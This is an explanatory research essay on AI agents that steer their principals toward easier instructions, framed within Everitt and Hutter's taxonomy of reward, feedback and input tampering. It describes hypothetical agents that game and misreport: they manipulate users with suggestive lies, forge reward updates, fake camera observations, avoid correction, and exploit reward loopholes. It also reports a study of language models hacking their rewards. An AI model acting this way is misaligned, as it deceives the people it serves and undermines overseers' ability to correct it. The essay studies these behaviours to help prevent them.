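# Inducing easy instructions as a form of feedback tampering

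## What it means for an agent to induce easy instructions

An AI agent induces easy instructions when it acts so that people ask it for easier tasks. If the agent is scored on how often it succeeds at what it is told to do, this raises its score without making it better at its work. AI safety researchers study this behaviour as an incentive problem. It arises from the quantity the agent maximizes, so it can occur even in an agent that understands every instruction perfectly.

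Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital entry *User maximization* (last edited in March 2016) describes an AI that chooses its policy, meaning its rule for acting in each situation, to maximize the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. If the instructions are a variable inside the formula for that probability rather than a constant outside it, the designers have "told the AI to try and get the user to give it easier instructions".

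Writing the formula out makes the point plainer. Suppose the user has already settled on one instruction, *i₀*, and nothing the agent does will change it. Then

X(p) = P(success | i₀, p)

and the agent can raise *X* only by getting better at *i₀*. Now suppose that the user's choice of instruction depends partly on what the agent does. Then

X(p) = Σᵢ P(i | p) · P(success | i, p)

where the sum runs over all the instructions the user might give. The agent can still work on the right-hand factor, its chance of success at each instruction. It can also work on the left-hand factor, and shift probability from hard instructions to easy ones. The maximization treats a gain from either factor as equally good.

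A companion entry, Yudkowsky's *User manipulation*, generalises this to any advanced AI whose goal involves steps that interact with its users. By default, such an AI has an incentive to optimize the users too. One of his cases is a "Task AGI", a system with general intelligence that pursues short-term goals its users choose (Yudkowsky 2016, *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*). He offers no model and no experiment, so the argument rests on the formula. It applies to systems that maximize something like the sum above, and not to a system for which the instruction is already a constant.

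### Principals, instructions and rewards

The principal is the person or body whose instructions the agent has to follow. For example, a householder might be the principal of a household robot and tell it to clean the oven. The robot's reward is a number that a scoring system computes using a rule called the reward function. The intended reward function is the rule the designers have in mind, something like "credit for leaving the house as the householder would like it". The implemented reward function is the cruder rule they can program, perhaps one point each time the householder marks a job as done.

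A reward function can easily fail to match what its designers want. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, gives the example of a cleaning robot. The designers want everything put where it belongs, but the reward function penalises visible clutter, so the robot may stuff things under tables and into the wrong cabinets.

Under the one-point rule, the householder's robot earns as much for "wipe the counter" as for "clean the oven". If it remarks at the right moment that the oven looks fine and the counter does not, it may be told to wipe the counter instead. "Wipe the counter" is then an easy instruction, meaning one that the agent is more likely to get credit for fulfilling than the instruction it would otherwise have received. An undemanding request that the householder would have made anyway is not induced. Because the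 definition depends on credit rather than accomplishment, an instruction can be easy either because the work is light or because the principal cannot check the result. A robot might get credit for "make sure the pipes behind the wall are sound" without ever looking at them.

An agent induces an easy instruction when it acts to get the principal to issue one *because* this raises the agent's expected success. An honest report that the oven is clean might change the instruction in the same way, so the agent's reason for acting matters.

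Designers still have good reasons to build agents that follow instructions. As *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* points out, designers don't have to specify human values precisely, and people can treat the system as a collaborator in correcting its own mistakes. Both advantages depend on the instructions coming from people, and an agent with Yudkowsky's objective has a reason to interfere with that.

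### Rocks and diamonds

Most of the formal work on this subject comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from reward. Its basic model is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode, a run of many steps.

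Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a toy world of this kind as their running example. An agent moves about a small grid, pushing objects in the manner of the puzzle game Sokoban. The grid holds one diamond, three rocks and a goal area. At each step *t* the reward is

R_t = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area)

An agent that brings in the diamond earns one point per step while the diamond stays there, and loses one point per step for each rock beside the diamond. The state consists of the positions of the agent and every object.

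A small change makes the grid a model of instruction-following. A principal occasionally calls out "diamond" or "rock", and the agent gets a point at each step when an object of the type last named is in the goal area. If a rock is two squares from the goal and the diamond is behind an obstacle, "rock" is the easy instruction. An agent that can influence the principal to call "rock" more often can score more points without learning to reach the diamond.

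### Reading incentives off a diagram

Everitt and Hutter draw causal influence diagrams to work out which things an agent could gain by influencing. Each diagram is a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Round nodes stand for chance events, which include anything the agent does not choose directly. Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, and diamond-shaped nodes stand for its rewards or, more generally, its utility. A solid arrow marks a causal influence. A dotted arrow into a decision, called an information link, shows what the agent knows when it chooses, and a policy may depend only on that information.

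For three steps of the original grid, the chance nodes are the states S₁, S₂ and S₃, the decisions are A₁ and A₂, and the rewards are R₁, R₂ and R₃. Each state and action has an arrow to the next state, and each state has an arrow to its own reward. A₁ can affect R₂ through the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂, and R₃ through A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃. No path leads from A₁ to R₁, which the agent has already collected.

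In the diagram, influencing an event X can be an instrumental goal, meaning one the agent pursues for the sake of reward, only if a directed path runs from one of the agent's decisions through X to a reward. The agent's actions leave scuff marks on the floor, but no reward depends on them, so the agent has no reason to care about them. The reward does depend on the rule that rocks lose the agent a point, and a different rule might give more reward, but no action in the plain version of the grid can change the rule.

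Let I₂ be the instruction in force at step 2 of the modified grid. Yudkowsky's condition, that the instruction is a variable inside the maximized quantity, holds when there are arrows from A₁ to I₂ and from I₂ to R₂. Without the arrow from A₁, the agent cannot change the instruction, so it has no incentive to seek an easier one.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, made the rule exact. They ask what would happen to expected utility if X alone took the value it would have had under some other decision *d*, while everything else went on as under the agent's actual choice. The agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on X if, for every optimal policy, that substitution changes the expected utility:

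E[U with X set as under d] ≠ E[U]

This definition excludes side effects. If every optimal policy changes X but the change does not affect utility, there is no incentive on X. The paper proves that a single-decision diagram can have such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

Their worked example closely resembles inducing easy instructions. A recommender system chooses posts, which affect the user's opinions. The system's reward is clicks, which depend on both the posts and the opinions. The user's opinions lie on a path from the system's choice of posts to its reward, so the system may gain by changing them. It might stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. In both cases, the agent's actions affect its reward through a person, and changing that person can make the agent's task easier.

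*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how a designer can use the rule to remove an incentive. A question-answering system earns reward for correct predictions. People read its answers and act on them, so it could make a prediction of bankruptcy come true by publishing it. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed tossing a biased coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is zero whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later checks it against the facts. Heads breaks the path just before the reward and tails breaks it just after the answer, so the system can never increase its reward by influencing people with its answers.

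#### Paths through the agent's own actions

Some paths to reward run through the agent's own later actions, and these give it a milder motive to influence the nodes along them. Suppose the agent can see the far corner of the grid only through a steamed-up window, and let O₂ be what it sees there at step 2. Wiping the glass at step 1 changes O₂, which can affect reward through the path A₁ → O₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. The agent gains if O₂ becomes more accurate, but it gains nothing by painting a diamond on the glass, because it would mislead only itself. Everitt and Hutter state the general principle that if every path from a node to a reward passes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only motive for influencing that node is to get better information about something further upstream. If even one path bypasses the agent's actions, the agent may gain by controlling the node's value, whether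 or not that value is true.

This exemption covers only the agent's *own* actions. The principal's choice of instruction is someone else's action, so a path that runs through it still counts as a path for control. The exemption also assumes that the agent's later actions serve the same objective as its earlier ones, which is not always true when new instructions keep arriving.

In the modified grid, the instruction has an arrow directly to the reward because it determines which object earns the point. The path A₁ → I₂ → R₂ bypasses the agent's later actions, so the agent can benefit from getting a particular instruction regardless of what the principal needs. If the instruction only informed the agent's choice of A₂, and the reward depended on something the instruction revealed, the agent would benefit from clearer instructions but not from easier ones.

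#### What a diagram cannot establish

The absence of a path in the diagram rules an incentive out, but the presence of one does not show that a particular system has the incentive. Everitt and colleagues say that a diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one way of filling in the probabilities and rewards produces it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) contains a parallel result for intention. With no path, the agent cannot cause the outcome at all, and with a suitable path, one can always construct a case in which the agent's utility depends entirely on that outcome. If the rock and the diamond in the modified grid are equally easy to fetch, the path through the instruction remains, but the agent gains nothing by using it. Diagrams also do not measure the strength of an incentive, so they cannot show whether inducing an easy instruction would earn more reward than doing the hard task.

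A finding that no incentive exists is reliable only if the diagram has the right arrows. Everitt and colleagues mention in the 2019 paper that a player of *Super Mario* can make the game run arbitrary code by entering the right sequence of moves. A designer whose diagram of the game had no arrow from the player's moves to the scoring program would wrongly rule out an incentive. An agent that has an incentive also may not act on it. Everitt and Hutter study incentives because they indicate what agents would do in the limit of increasing capability, but they grant that an agent's behaviour also depends on its training algorithm, its training data and the random numbers it started from.

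### Tampering and gaming

An agent can collect reward that its designers did not intend through reward gaming or reward tampering. In reward gaming, it exploits a badly specified reward function without changing any part of the reward process. In reward tampering, it inappropriately influences the reward function, the information that function receives, or the human feedback that trains it. Everitt and Hutter describe a tampering agent as changing its objective to fit the world, instead of changing the world to fit its objective as an agent normally would.

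The grid can illustrate both gaming and tampering. Suppose the designers had carelessly given a point each time a diamond *enters* the goal area. The agent could repeatedly push one diamond in and out, which is gaming. Suppose instead that they kept the original rule but stored the value of a rock on a floor tile, and the value changes from −1 to +1 when the agent steps on the tile. The agent could step on the tile and fill the goal area with rocks, which is tampering.

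Milder gaming is easy to find in language models, though the evidence needs careful reading. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) rewrote a set of classic gridworlds as text and tested four models from 2025 on them, recording both the observed reward and a hidden score for what the designers intended. In one grid, which had a short cut through a hazardous area, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 in observed reward but 13.39 on the hidden score. In another, a boat race, the same model stepped on and off a single rewarding tile instead of going round the course. It averaged only 9.43 in observed reward, while a Qwen model that completed its laps averaged 24.07. The prompts also didn't state the aim of the task. When the researchers told a weaker Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, so at least part of its failure came from not knowing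 the aim.

Researchers distinguish gaming from tampering in different ways. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a 2026 review, treats them as related but distinct phenomena. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases into systems that satisfy the letter of the task and systems that break the intended limits of their environment, and they acknowledge that these categories overlap.

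Inducing an easy instruction is hard to classify as gaming or tampering under either scheme. The household robot's rule, one point for each job marked done, never changes, which looks like gaming. But the instruction decides which job earns the point, and the robot has steered the instruction toward a job it can easily do, which looks like tampering. A change in the instruction is not enough to show tampering, because the principal is entitled to change it. Everitt and Hutter therefore distinguish tampering from legitimate correction by what initiated the change and whom it benefits.

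If this behaviour is a form of tampering with human feedback, what does that classification make clear that Yudkowsky's few lines did not, and do the remedies designed for feedback tampering apply to it? How do instruction-followers differ from the agents for which Everitt and Hutter built their scheme, which use feedback to learn one lasting reward function? Obedience alone does not stop an agent from inducing easy instructions. *Human Control* (2023) formally defines an agent that reliably shuts down when a properly informed human asks it to, and an agent can meet that definition while still influencing "the instructions they give about things other than shutdown".

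## How reward tampering is divided into kinds

Everitt and Hutter have defined feedback tampering in two different ways, and the choice of definition affects whether inducing an easy instruction counts as feedback tampering. Their August 2019 paper divides reward tampering into three kinds. The March 2021 revision, which added Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as co-authors, divides it into two.

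Both versions assume that an agent gets its reward in the same way. A mechanism such as a camera feeds information about the world to the program that implements the reward function, and a person often supplies data to train or update that program. An agent can raise its reward by interfering with the program, the information or the data.

### The three kinds of 2019

In reward function tampering, the agent changes the program itself. Everitt and Hutter write the reward at step *t* as

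R_t = R(S_t; Θᴿ_t)

where S_t is the state of the world and Θᴿ_t, the reward parameter, records how the reward function is currently set. In the grid, the parameter consists of two numbers, the value of a diamond and the value of a rock. When the agent steps on the tile that makes rocks valuable, the path to its reward is

A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → R₂

though the change pays nothing until there is a rock in the goal area. A biological parallel comes from James Olds and Peter Milner, who in 1954 put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats got so used to pressing the button that they forgot to eat and sleep.

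In feedback tampering, the agent leaves the program alone and influences the data from which the program learns. Designers often train a reward function on human judgments because they can't write down a good one from scratch. A component called a reward model converts the judgments into a reward parameter. Let D₂ be the data that arrive at step 2. They depend on what the person wants, but they also depend on the situation in which the person gives them, and the agent has a hand in the situation. The path is

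A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → R₂

and the reward model may work exactly as its designers built it the whole way along.

The 2019 example has two advisers in the grid, an expert who reports the user's wishes correctly and a fool who does not. Everitt and Hutter also work through a small numerical version. On each turn the agent can ask the expert, ask the fool, try for a rock or try for a diamond. Trying for a rock always works, and trying for a diamond works one time in four. The fool always answers "rock". The agent gets a point when what it has gathered matches the latest answer. The calculation starts with two turns left, just after the expert has told the agent that the user wants diamonds.

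If the agent tries for a diamond on both turns, it expects 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 points. If it spends one turn on the fool and the next on a rock, it expects 0 + 1 = 1 point. A standard reinforcement learner therefore goes to the fool.

The comparison extends easily to longer episodes. Let *p* be the chance of getting a diamond and *n* the number of turns. Honest work earns *np* points on average and a visit to the fool earns *n* − 1, so the fool is the better choice whenever

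p < 1 − 1/n

With two turns, the agent prefers to visit the fool if its chance of fetching a diamond is below one half. With twenty turns, it prefers the fool even if that chance is 94%. The incentive grows with the length of the episode because the visit takes only one turn, while the easier reward lasts for the rest of the episode.

When the fool says "rock", an easy object starts to earn points, much as it does when the principal says "rock" in the grid with instructions. But the principal is entitled to decide what the agent should fetch, whereas the fool is a bad source of information about wishes that stay fixed.

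In input tampering, the agent corrupts the information that reaches the reward function. The function never sees the world directly. It sees an observation O_t, which depends on the state of the world and on a second parameter, Θᴼ_t, describing how the world gets turned into observations. The path is

A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂

In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, so the car stops driving.

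Some real cases are hard to classify because one person can have more than one role in this scheme. Everitt and Hutter list under input tampering a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand so that it looked to a human viewer as if it were grasping it. The robot came from work on learning from human preferences, in which people's judgments of the robot's behaviour train the reward function. The robot therefore misled an observer whose mistaken judgments were also training data, so either label, input tampering or feedback tampering, seems defensible. When a principal both chooses the task and judges the result, an agent can mislead that person in either role.

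### From three kinds to two

The 2021 version keeps input tampering but treats feedback tampering as a form of reward function tampering, because editing the program and misleading its teachers both result in an implemented reward function that the designers did not want. To cover both cases with one definition, Everitt and Hutter introduce "intended-RF conditions", where RF stands for reward function.

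Designers make assumptions, whether or not they write them down, under which they hope the implemented reward function will match the intended one, either immediately or eventually. These assumptions are called the intended-RF conditions. They usually include that the agent does not tamper with the program's source code or with the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences that function by causing at least one of the conditions to fail. The formal model represents the conditions as a set of state-action pairs, which specify what the agent may do in which situations.

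In a new version of the grid, the implemented reward function starts out wrong and rewards rocks. If the agent passes through the user's square, the values change to the intended ones, −1 for a rock and +1 for a diamond. Two other tiles each flip one of the values between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on them. The intended-RF conditions are that the agent neither walks around the user nor visits the tiles. The best policy for a standard agent is to set both values to +1 and then collect both rocks and diamonds.

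Walking around the user changes nothing in the program, but it still counts as tampering because it prevents a correction the designers were relying on. The definition therefore covers an agent that merely avoids feedback.

The physical facts do not settle whether tampering has occurred. As Everitt and Hutter point out, nobody can identify reward function tampering in an ordinary Markov decision process. Somebody has to specify which part of the world is the reward function and which conditions should hold. The probabilities don't help either, since the model uses one distribution,

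P(Θᴿ_{t+1} | Θᴿ_t, Θᴿ_*, S_t, A_t)

to describe every change in the reward parameter, where Θᴿ_* is the intended parameter. That distribution covers genuine corrections by the user as well as the agent's meddling. Only the conditions separate them.

#### What the merger gains and loses

The 2021 definition handles some cases that would be disputed under the older scheme. Suppose an agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself a forged one that gives the maximum reward for everything. One could argue about whether the agent has rewritten its program or corrupted the process that trains it. Intended-RF conditions make that argument unnecessary, because designers who rely on the manufacturer's updates are plainly relying on those updates being genuine. The definition also gives some meaning to the word "inappropriate", on which any account of tampering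 otherwise largely depends.

But the merged diagram has no separate node for the human data, which is the node of interest to anyone asking whether an agent will manipulate its principal. The single path A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → R₂ now represents both an agent that overwrites a file and an agent that misleads a person. Feedback data reappear in the 2021 diagrams only for one remedy, in which the agent learns the user's wishes directly.

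The merger also hides a difference in whether an agent should protect its reward function. An agent that takes later changes of objective into account when it plans may try to keep the reward function it has. This is useful if the designers installed the right function at the start, because the agent guards it against accidents, but harmful if the function is still being learned, because the agent freezes it at a stage the designers meant to be temporary. In the 2021 grid, an agent of this type stays off the tiles but also avoids the user, and keeps gathering rocks. Everitt and Hutter write in the 2021 version that the choice depends on whether protecting the reward function matters more than letting the user change it. Separating the kinds makes it clearer that preservation tends to help against reward function tampering and to do harm where people are supposed to keep supplying feedback.

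In practice, the 2021 definition is also only as precise as the conditions that designers supply. Designers can state exactly that an agent must not write to a certain file, but it is much harder to write an exact condition about how an agent may talk to a person.

### Other ways of dividing the subject

An earlier scheme by the same two researchers starts from the designers' arrangements instead of the agent's targets. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, distinguish systems with a preprogrammed reward function, systems in which a human acts as an external reward function, and systems that learn a reward function interactively. The household robot, which earns a point when the householder marks a job as done, belongs with the systems that a human rewards directly. The report defines misalignment as an expected distance,

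E[ |u_human − u_agent| ]

where u_human is the designer's utility, re-expressed in terms of what the agent can observe, and u_agent is the agent's own. Both are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that the choice of units makes no difference. This definition measures how far the agent's goals are from the designer's without regard to how they came apart. An agent that exploits a loophole and an agent that edits its own software could receive the same score. The two men later marked the report as superseded by their 2019 paper, which offers causal paths where the report has a distance.

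Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, divides wireheading into an easy and a hard problem. The term comes from the rat experiments and refers to an agent taking over its own source of reward. In the easy problem, the agent could corrupt its own evaluation of outcomes, and designers can respond by having it judge future outcomes with its current evaluation. The hard problem arises when the evaluation has to come from people, whom the agent may manipulate. Everitt matched the easy problem to reward function tampering and the hard problem to feedback tampering. This is a reason to prefer the 2019 division for studying instructions, since the 2021 category combines the two problems.

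A finer division of the agent's internal machinery comes from Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*. An embedded agent is one that is part of the world it acts on, so that its actions can reach its own components. They identify six things such an agent might corrupt:

- the reward signal, meaning the number itself
- the reward function that produces the number
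- the observation signal
- the observation function
- the agent's belief about the world
- the procedure by which the agent updates that belief

They tested four of these routes, those through rewards and observations, in grids of between 7 × 7 and 20 × 20 squares. The agents were approximations of AIXI, a theoretical model of an optimal learner with unlimited computing power. In the basic test, one blue tile replaced the agent's reward with the largest whole number the programming language handles safely, about 10¹⁶. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently used the tile, while those with limited planning sometimes missed it. Variants of the tile for the other three routes also attracted the agents. These tests confirm what the diagrams predict, but only for an agent whose world contains a square that does all the tampering for it. They provide little evidence about whether a system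 would find such a route on its own.

None of the six routes involves human feedback. Majha and colleagues model a person who programs the reward function once and never updates it, so the agent has no later feedback to interfere with. They call an agent vulnerable to wireheading if it chooses to behave differently from an agent with no access to its own internal parts. They also conjecture that the only other type of misalignment is specification gaming, in which an agent exploits flaws in the design of its reward function.

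By that test, inducing an easy instruction would not be wireheading. A household robot whose hardware and software were sealed off from the world could still remark, in ordinary speech, that the oven looks fine, and gain just as much by it. If the conjecture is right, the behaviour must be specification gaming, and the flaw is a reward rule that gives equal credit for every job. Everitt and Hutter (2019), however, count the human source of the reward function as part of the process an agent can tamper with, even though that human is outside the agent. Whether the behaviour is tampering therefore depends partly on whether one includes the principal in the reward process.

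### Input tampering and belief-based rewards

Input tampering is a separate kind in both versions of the taxonomy. The 2021 definition concerns the relationship between what the reward function observes and the features of the world that matter for the task. Some variation in this relationship is harmless, such as the change in a robot's camera view when it turns its head. The agent tampers when it pushes the relationship beyond the range the designers intended.

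The restriction to task-relevant features is needed because a camera shows whatever is in front of it. If a robot holds a photograph of a clean kitchen up to the lens, the camera still works, and its image depends on the complete state of the world in the same way as before, but the image no longer shows the state of the kitchen.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this in the grid by having the agent and the reward function share a camera that shows only the squares near the agent. By visiting certain tiles, the agent can add fake diamonds to the picture, and these move with it. To get the most reward, it covers the whole view with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area. This also blinds the agent, so in the 2019 version it benefits from scouting and memorising the route first. The need for information restrains the agent somewhat, but this restraint disappears if the reward function has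 its own camera.

Both versions of the paper describe input tampering as a special case of reward gaming, in which the agent exploits the reward program's inability to infer the true state of the world. The program in this grid runs as written, and it gives the reward because it wasn't designed to check for drawings on the lens. Other gaming doesn't change the observations, as when an agent visits states to which the designers carelessly gave a high reward.

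#### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

Designers can keep an agent from tampering with its reward function by having it evaluate all future outcomes with its current function. To prevent tampering with observations in the same way, the agent would have to evaluate future outcomes using the current relationship between the world and its camera. This is much harder, because the reward function is a program that designers can run on any input, while the relationship between the world and a camera is complicated and largely outside their control.

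A history-based reward function would work in principle. It depends on everything the agent has done and observed, so it could give reward only as long as the agent had followed one particular policy known to complete the task. In the grid, it would reward an agent that takes one step up, one step to the right and stops. But a designer who knew the right policy could usually just program it, without using a reward.

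The more promising remedy comes from Bill Hibbard, who proposed in 2012 that rewards should depend on the agent's beliefs about the world. Everitt and Hutter call these "model-based rewards" in 2019 and "belief-based rewards" in 2021. The 2019 version gives procedures for an agent with ordinary rewards and for one with Hibbard's. Both agents infer the current state from what they have seen, and both simulate what would happen under each possible policy. The ordinary agent then picks the policy with the highest value of

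Σ R(O_k)

which adds up rewards for the predicted observations. The belief-based agent picks the policy with the highest value of

Σ R(S_k)

which adds up rewards for the predicted states.

Suppose an agent can either push the real diamond into the goal area or tape fake diamonds to the lens. The ordinary agent predicts that its camera will show more diamonds with the tape, so it prefers the tape. The belief-based agent predicts that the tape will leave the goal area empty, so it expects no reward from that plan. It still uses observations to keep its beliefs about the world accurate, but it can't get reward for an observation it knows to be false.

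#### Whether the agent would corrupt its beliefs

If an agent's reward depends on its beliefs, it might seem to have a reason to deceive itself. Majha and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that gets more reward the tidier it believes a room to be, and that stores this belief in its memory. If the robot can inspect and edit its memory, it may write in whichever belief yields the most reward. It could also replace the routine that updates its beliefs. The researchers conclude that it is unclear whether correct Bayesian updating, which fixes how a belief should respond to evidence, would rule this out.

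Everitt and Hutter (2019) claim that none of the agents in their paper has an incentive of this kind. An agent chooses its next action using its *current* beliefs about what the world will be like. It can predict that editing its memory would make its future self believe in a heap of diamonds, but also that the heap would not exist, so it has no reason to make the edit.

The two papers describe different agents. In the diagram by Majha and colleagues, the reward at each step depends on the belief the agent actually holds at that step, even if the agent has corrupted it. Everitt and Hutter explain in a footnote that one could build such an agent by replacing its predictions of future states with predictions of its own future mental states. The defence therefore depends on how the designers write the objective, and on treating the planner and its model of the world as a single agent. A planner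 trained against a separate model often finds policies that score well only because of errors in the model. The 2019 paper describes this as less dangerous than the other failures, since it usually leaves the system ineffective.

The 2021 version examines a subtler problem, which arises when the way an agent represents its beliefs changes. One predictive model might record 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another might record it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses these numbers would encourage opposite behaviour under the two models, even though the world was the same. An agent that considers such changes when planning may try to preserve its current model. If it ignores them, it has no reason to influence the model, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

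#### What the remedy leaves open

Belief-based rewards work only if the reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly. If it misreads some belief states, the agent can earn reward by entering one of them. For instance, the reward function must respond to beliefs about diamonds but not to beliefs about drawings of diamonds, and the agent's internal representation may not clearly separate the two. The beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. They can't hold more information than the agent's history of actions and observations provides, and training a model to predict observations creates no pressure to track facts that no future observation could reveal.

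An instruction can be easy because the householder can't check the result or because the work is light. For an agent that follows instructions, belief-based rewards would remove only the first of these. A robot with such rewards gets credit for "make sure the pipes behind the wall are sound" only if it believes that they are sound, so it has to find out. If it can't find out, the instruction becomes hard, or even impossible, to get credit for. When the robot is told to "wipe the counter", it does the light work, correctly believes that the counter is clean, and gets credit. It therefore still does better when the householder asks it to clean the counter rather than the oven.

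## Why an instruction can be classed as feedback

If a householder asks a robot to wipe the counter and it does so, the robot has done its job properly. Any fault lies in how the householder came to ask for the counter instead of the oven. Whether the robot has tampered with feedback depends on how instructions affect its reward and on what it did to get that instruction.

The case for calling it feedback tampering has four premises:

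1. Instructions are data that people provide and that set the standard for the agent's success.
2. The agent can influence which instructions people give.
3. When the agent uses this influence to get an easier instruction, it breaks conditions that the principal relies on.
4. The easier instruction raises the agent's measured success.

Inducing easy instructions counts as feedback tampering, rather than another kind of tampering, because instructions are taken to be data. The agent has an incentive because its actions influence the instruction, and the resulting instruction lets it score higher. The influence is inappropriate because it breaks the conditions. If influence and a higher score were enough, every robot that truthfully reported a clean oven would be tampering.

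Any one of the premises can fail while the others hold. A machine that works through a job list somebody wrote last year can't influence its instructions. An honest report breaks no condition, and an agent that judges everything by its current instruction gains nothing from a new one. But the whole argument fails if instructions are not feedback, and there is some reason to doubt that they are, since "feedback" usually means a comment on work already done.

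### What a reward model does with an instruction

In both versions of their tampering paper, Everitt and Hutter list "verbal instructions" among the forms that user data can take. The 2019 list also includes expert demonstrations, the user's own actions and advice about the value of a course of action. The 2021 list adds comparisons between recorded runs and reward functions that the user writes down. They don't argue for including instructions in either version, so the lists alone are weak support. The mathematics in the 2019 version gives a better reason.

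There, the reward model, RM, computes the reward parameter from all the data so far:

Θ_t = RM(D₁, …, D_t)

A reward model can learn from different kinds of data. If the data are comparisons between runs, it might search for the parameter that explains as many of the principal's choices as possible. The data at each step could instead be the principal's instruction, or nothing if the principal is silent, and the reward model could keep only the latest instruction. The parameter would then award a point for a diamond after the instruction "diamonds" and a point for a rock after "rocks".

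This reward model is crude, but Everitt and Hutter use the same rule in their numerical example with the expert and the fool, where only the latest answer counts. An instruction-follower that maximizes its total success is therefore a reward-modelling agent whose reward model uses only the latest feedback.

Everitt and Hutter claim that standard reward-modelling agents may have an incentive to tamper with feedback, unless the reward model does not depend on the user's feedback. The same reasoning applies to instructions. An agent can raise its score by changing the principal's words only if its score depends on those words. Rewarding obedience is therefore part of the cause, and tying reward more closely to what people ask for does not remove the incentive.

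The instruction also does the job that feedback has in this kind of system. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates learning what to achieve, which the reward model does from the user's feedback, from learning how to achieve it, which the agent does by trial and error. An instruction specifies what to achieve. Everitt and Hutter make the same distinction when they say they want the user, not the agent, to decide what a good state is, as a principal does by saying "diamonds".

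#### Instructions as inputs

A sceptic could write the reward as R(S_t, I_t), where R never changes and the instruction I_t is one of its inputs. Inducing an easy instruction would then look like input tampering. Both ways of writing the reward give the same values, so we can't tell from the algebra which is right.

An input to the reward function, such as a camera image, describes the state of the world. The instruction "Wipe the counter" doesn't describe the kitchen, so it can't misdescribe it. Belief-based rewards also remove the incentive to tamper with a camera, but not the incentive to influence which instruction is given. If a category is supposed to group problems with the same solution, inducing easy instructions doesn't belong with putting fake diamonds on a camera lens.

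### The suggestive question

One of the hypothetical cases of feedback tampering in the 2019 paper is very close to an easy instruction. A robot can collect rocks more easily than diamonds, so it asks its user what Everitt and Hutter call a "suggestive question", assuring the user that people who ask their agents for rocks will enjoy great luxury in the afterlife. The user is then very likely to answer "rocks".

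The answer comes from the right person through the proper channel, and the robot neither alters its own software nor forges a message. It tells the robot to collect rocks from then on, and the robot wants that answer because rocks are easier to collect. The example would work the same way if the answer were called an instruction.

The objection to the robot's conduct changes slightly. Everitt and Hutter say the suggestive question and its predictable answer together form a misleading data point for the reward model. The user would have said "rocks" whether or not they preferred rocks, so the answer gives no information about what they prefer. This explanation assumes that the user has a lasting preference that the answer could reveal.

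An instruction-follower may have no use for such a preference. It treats "rocks" as an order, and by the time the user gives that order, they may sincerely want rocks for the sake of the afterlife. The example is therefore good evidence that a request for a particular object can be feedback. It is weaker evidence that steering a request is always improper, because this robot tells an outrageous lie, and a robot that only asked "Would rocks do?" would be much harder to condemn.

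### Orders and verdicts

Feedback normally comes after the work, and an instruction comes before it. A teacher gives feedback by marking an essay, not by setting the question. By this reasoning, a pupil who talks the teacher into setting an easier question may have done something wrong but has not tampered with the marking.

Part of this objection is only about the word "feedback". Leike and colleagues list several ways for a user to communicate intentions to an agent: demonstrations, "feedback" such as scores or preferences between runs, or an explicit objective function. Later in the same paper, however, they call demonstrations a well-established form of feedback, and a demonstration shows the agent what to do without judging anything it has done. Everitt and Hutter use the word still more broadly, for any data the user provides from which the agent infers what the user wants.

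The examples in the 2019 paper don't fit the restriction to past conduct either. In the numerical example, the expert tells the agent what the user wants at the first step, before the agent has gathered anything. In another example, a city puts an AI in charge of its water, electricity, traffic and public funding, and the AI learns the residents' preferences from a web page. Residents click on the page to request better-funded schools in next year's budget. Everitt and Hutter count it as feedback tampering when the AI finds that it can submit unlimited clicks itself.

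The same list does include a case of tampering with a judgment about the past, in which an AI gives its user false memories of a good deed for which it has not yet received a reward. Everitt and Hutter put this case in the same category as the robot angling for rocks, and the formula for the reward parameter shows why. The data that arrive at step *t* affect the reward at step *t* and at later steps, never the reward already collected. If a person gives yesterday's rock a poor rating, the reward model lowers the value of rocks from now on. An agent that plans ahead cares about the rating because of this effect on later rewards, and it cares about an instruction for the same reason. Some researchers even train reward functions on people's judgments of hypothetical situations, which involve no past conduct.

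The objection is partly right, because an instruction doesn't correct the agent, and a system that keeps verdicts honest may leave instructions unprotected. Leike and colleagues propose that agents trained on simpler tasks should help people judge results they can't easily judge themselves. If an agent has written a fantasy novel, for instance, helpers could summarise the plot and check the grammar so that the user needn't read all of it. Such helpers would catch a robot that had stuffed the clutter into a cupboard. But if the robot had talked its user into asking for rocks, the helpers would correctly confirm that it had delivered them.

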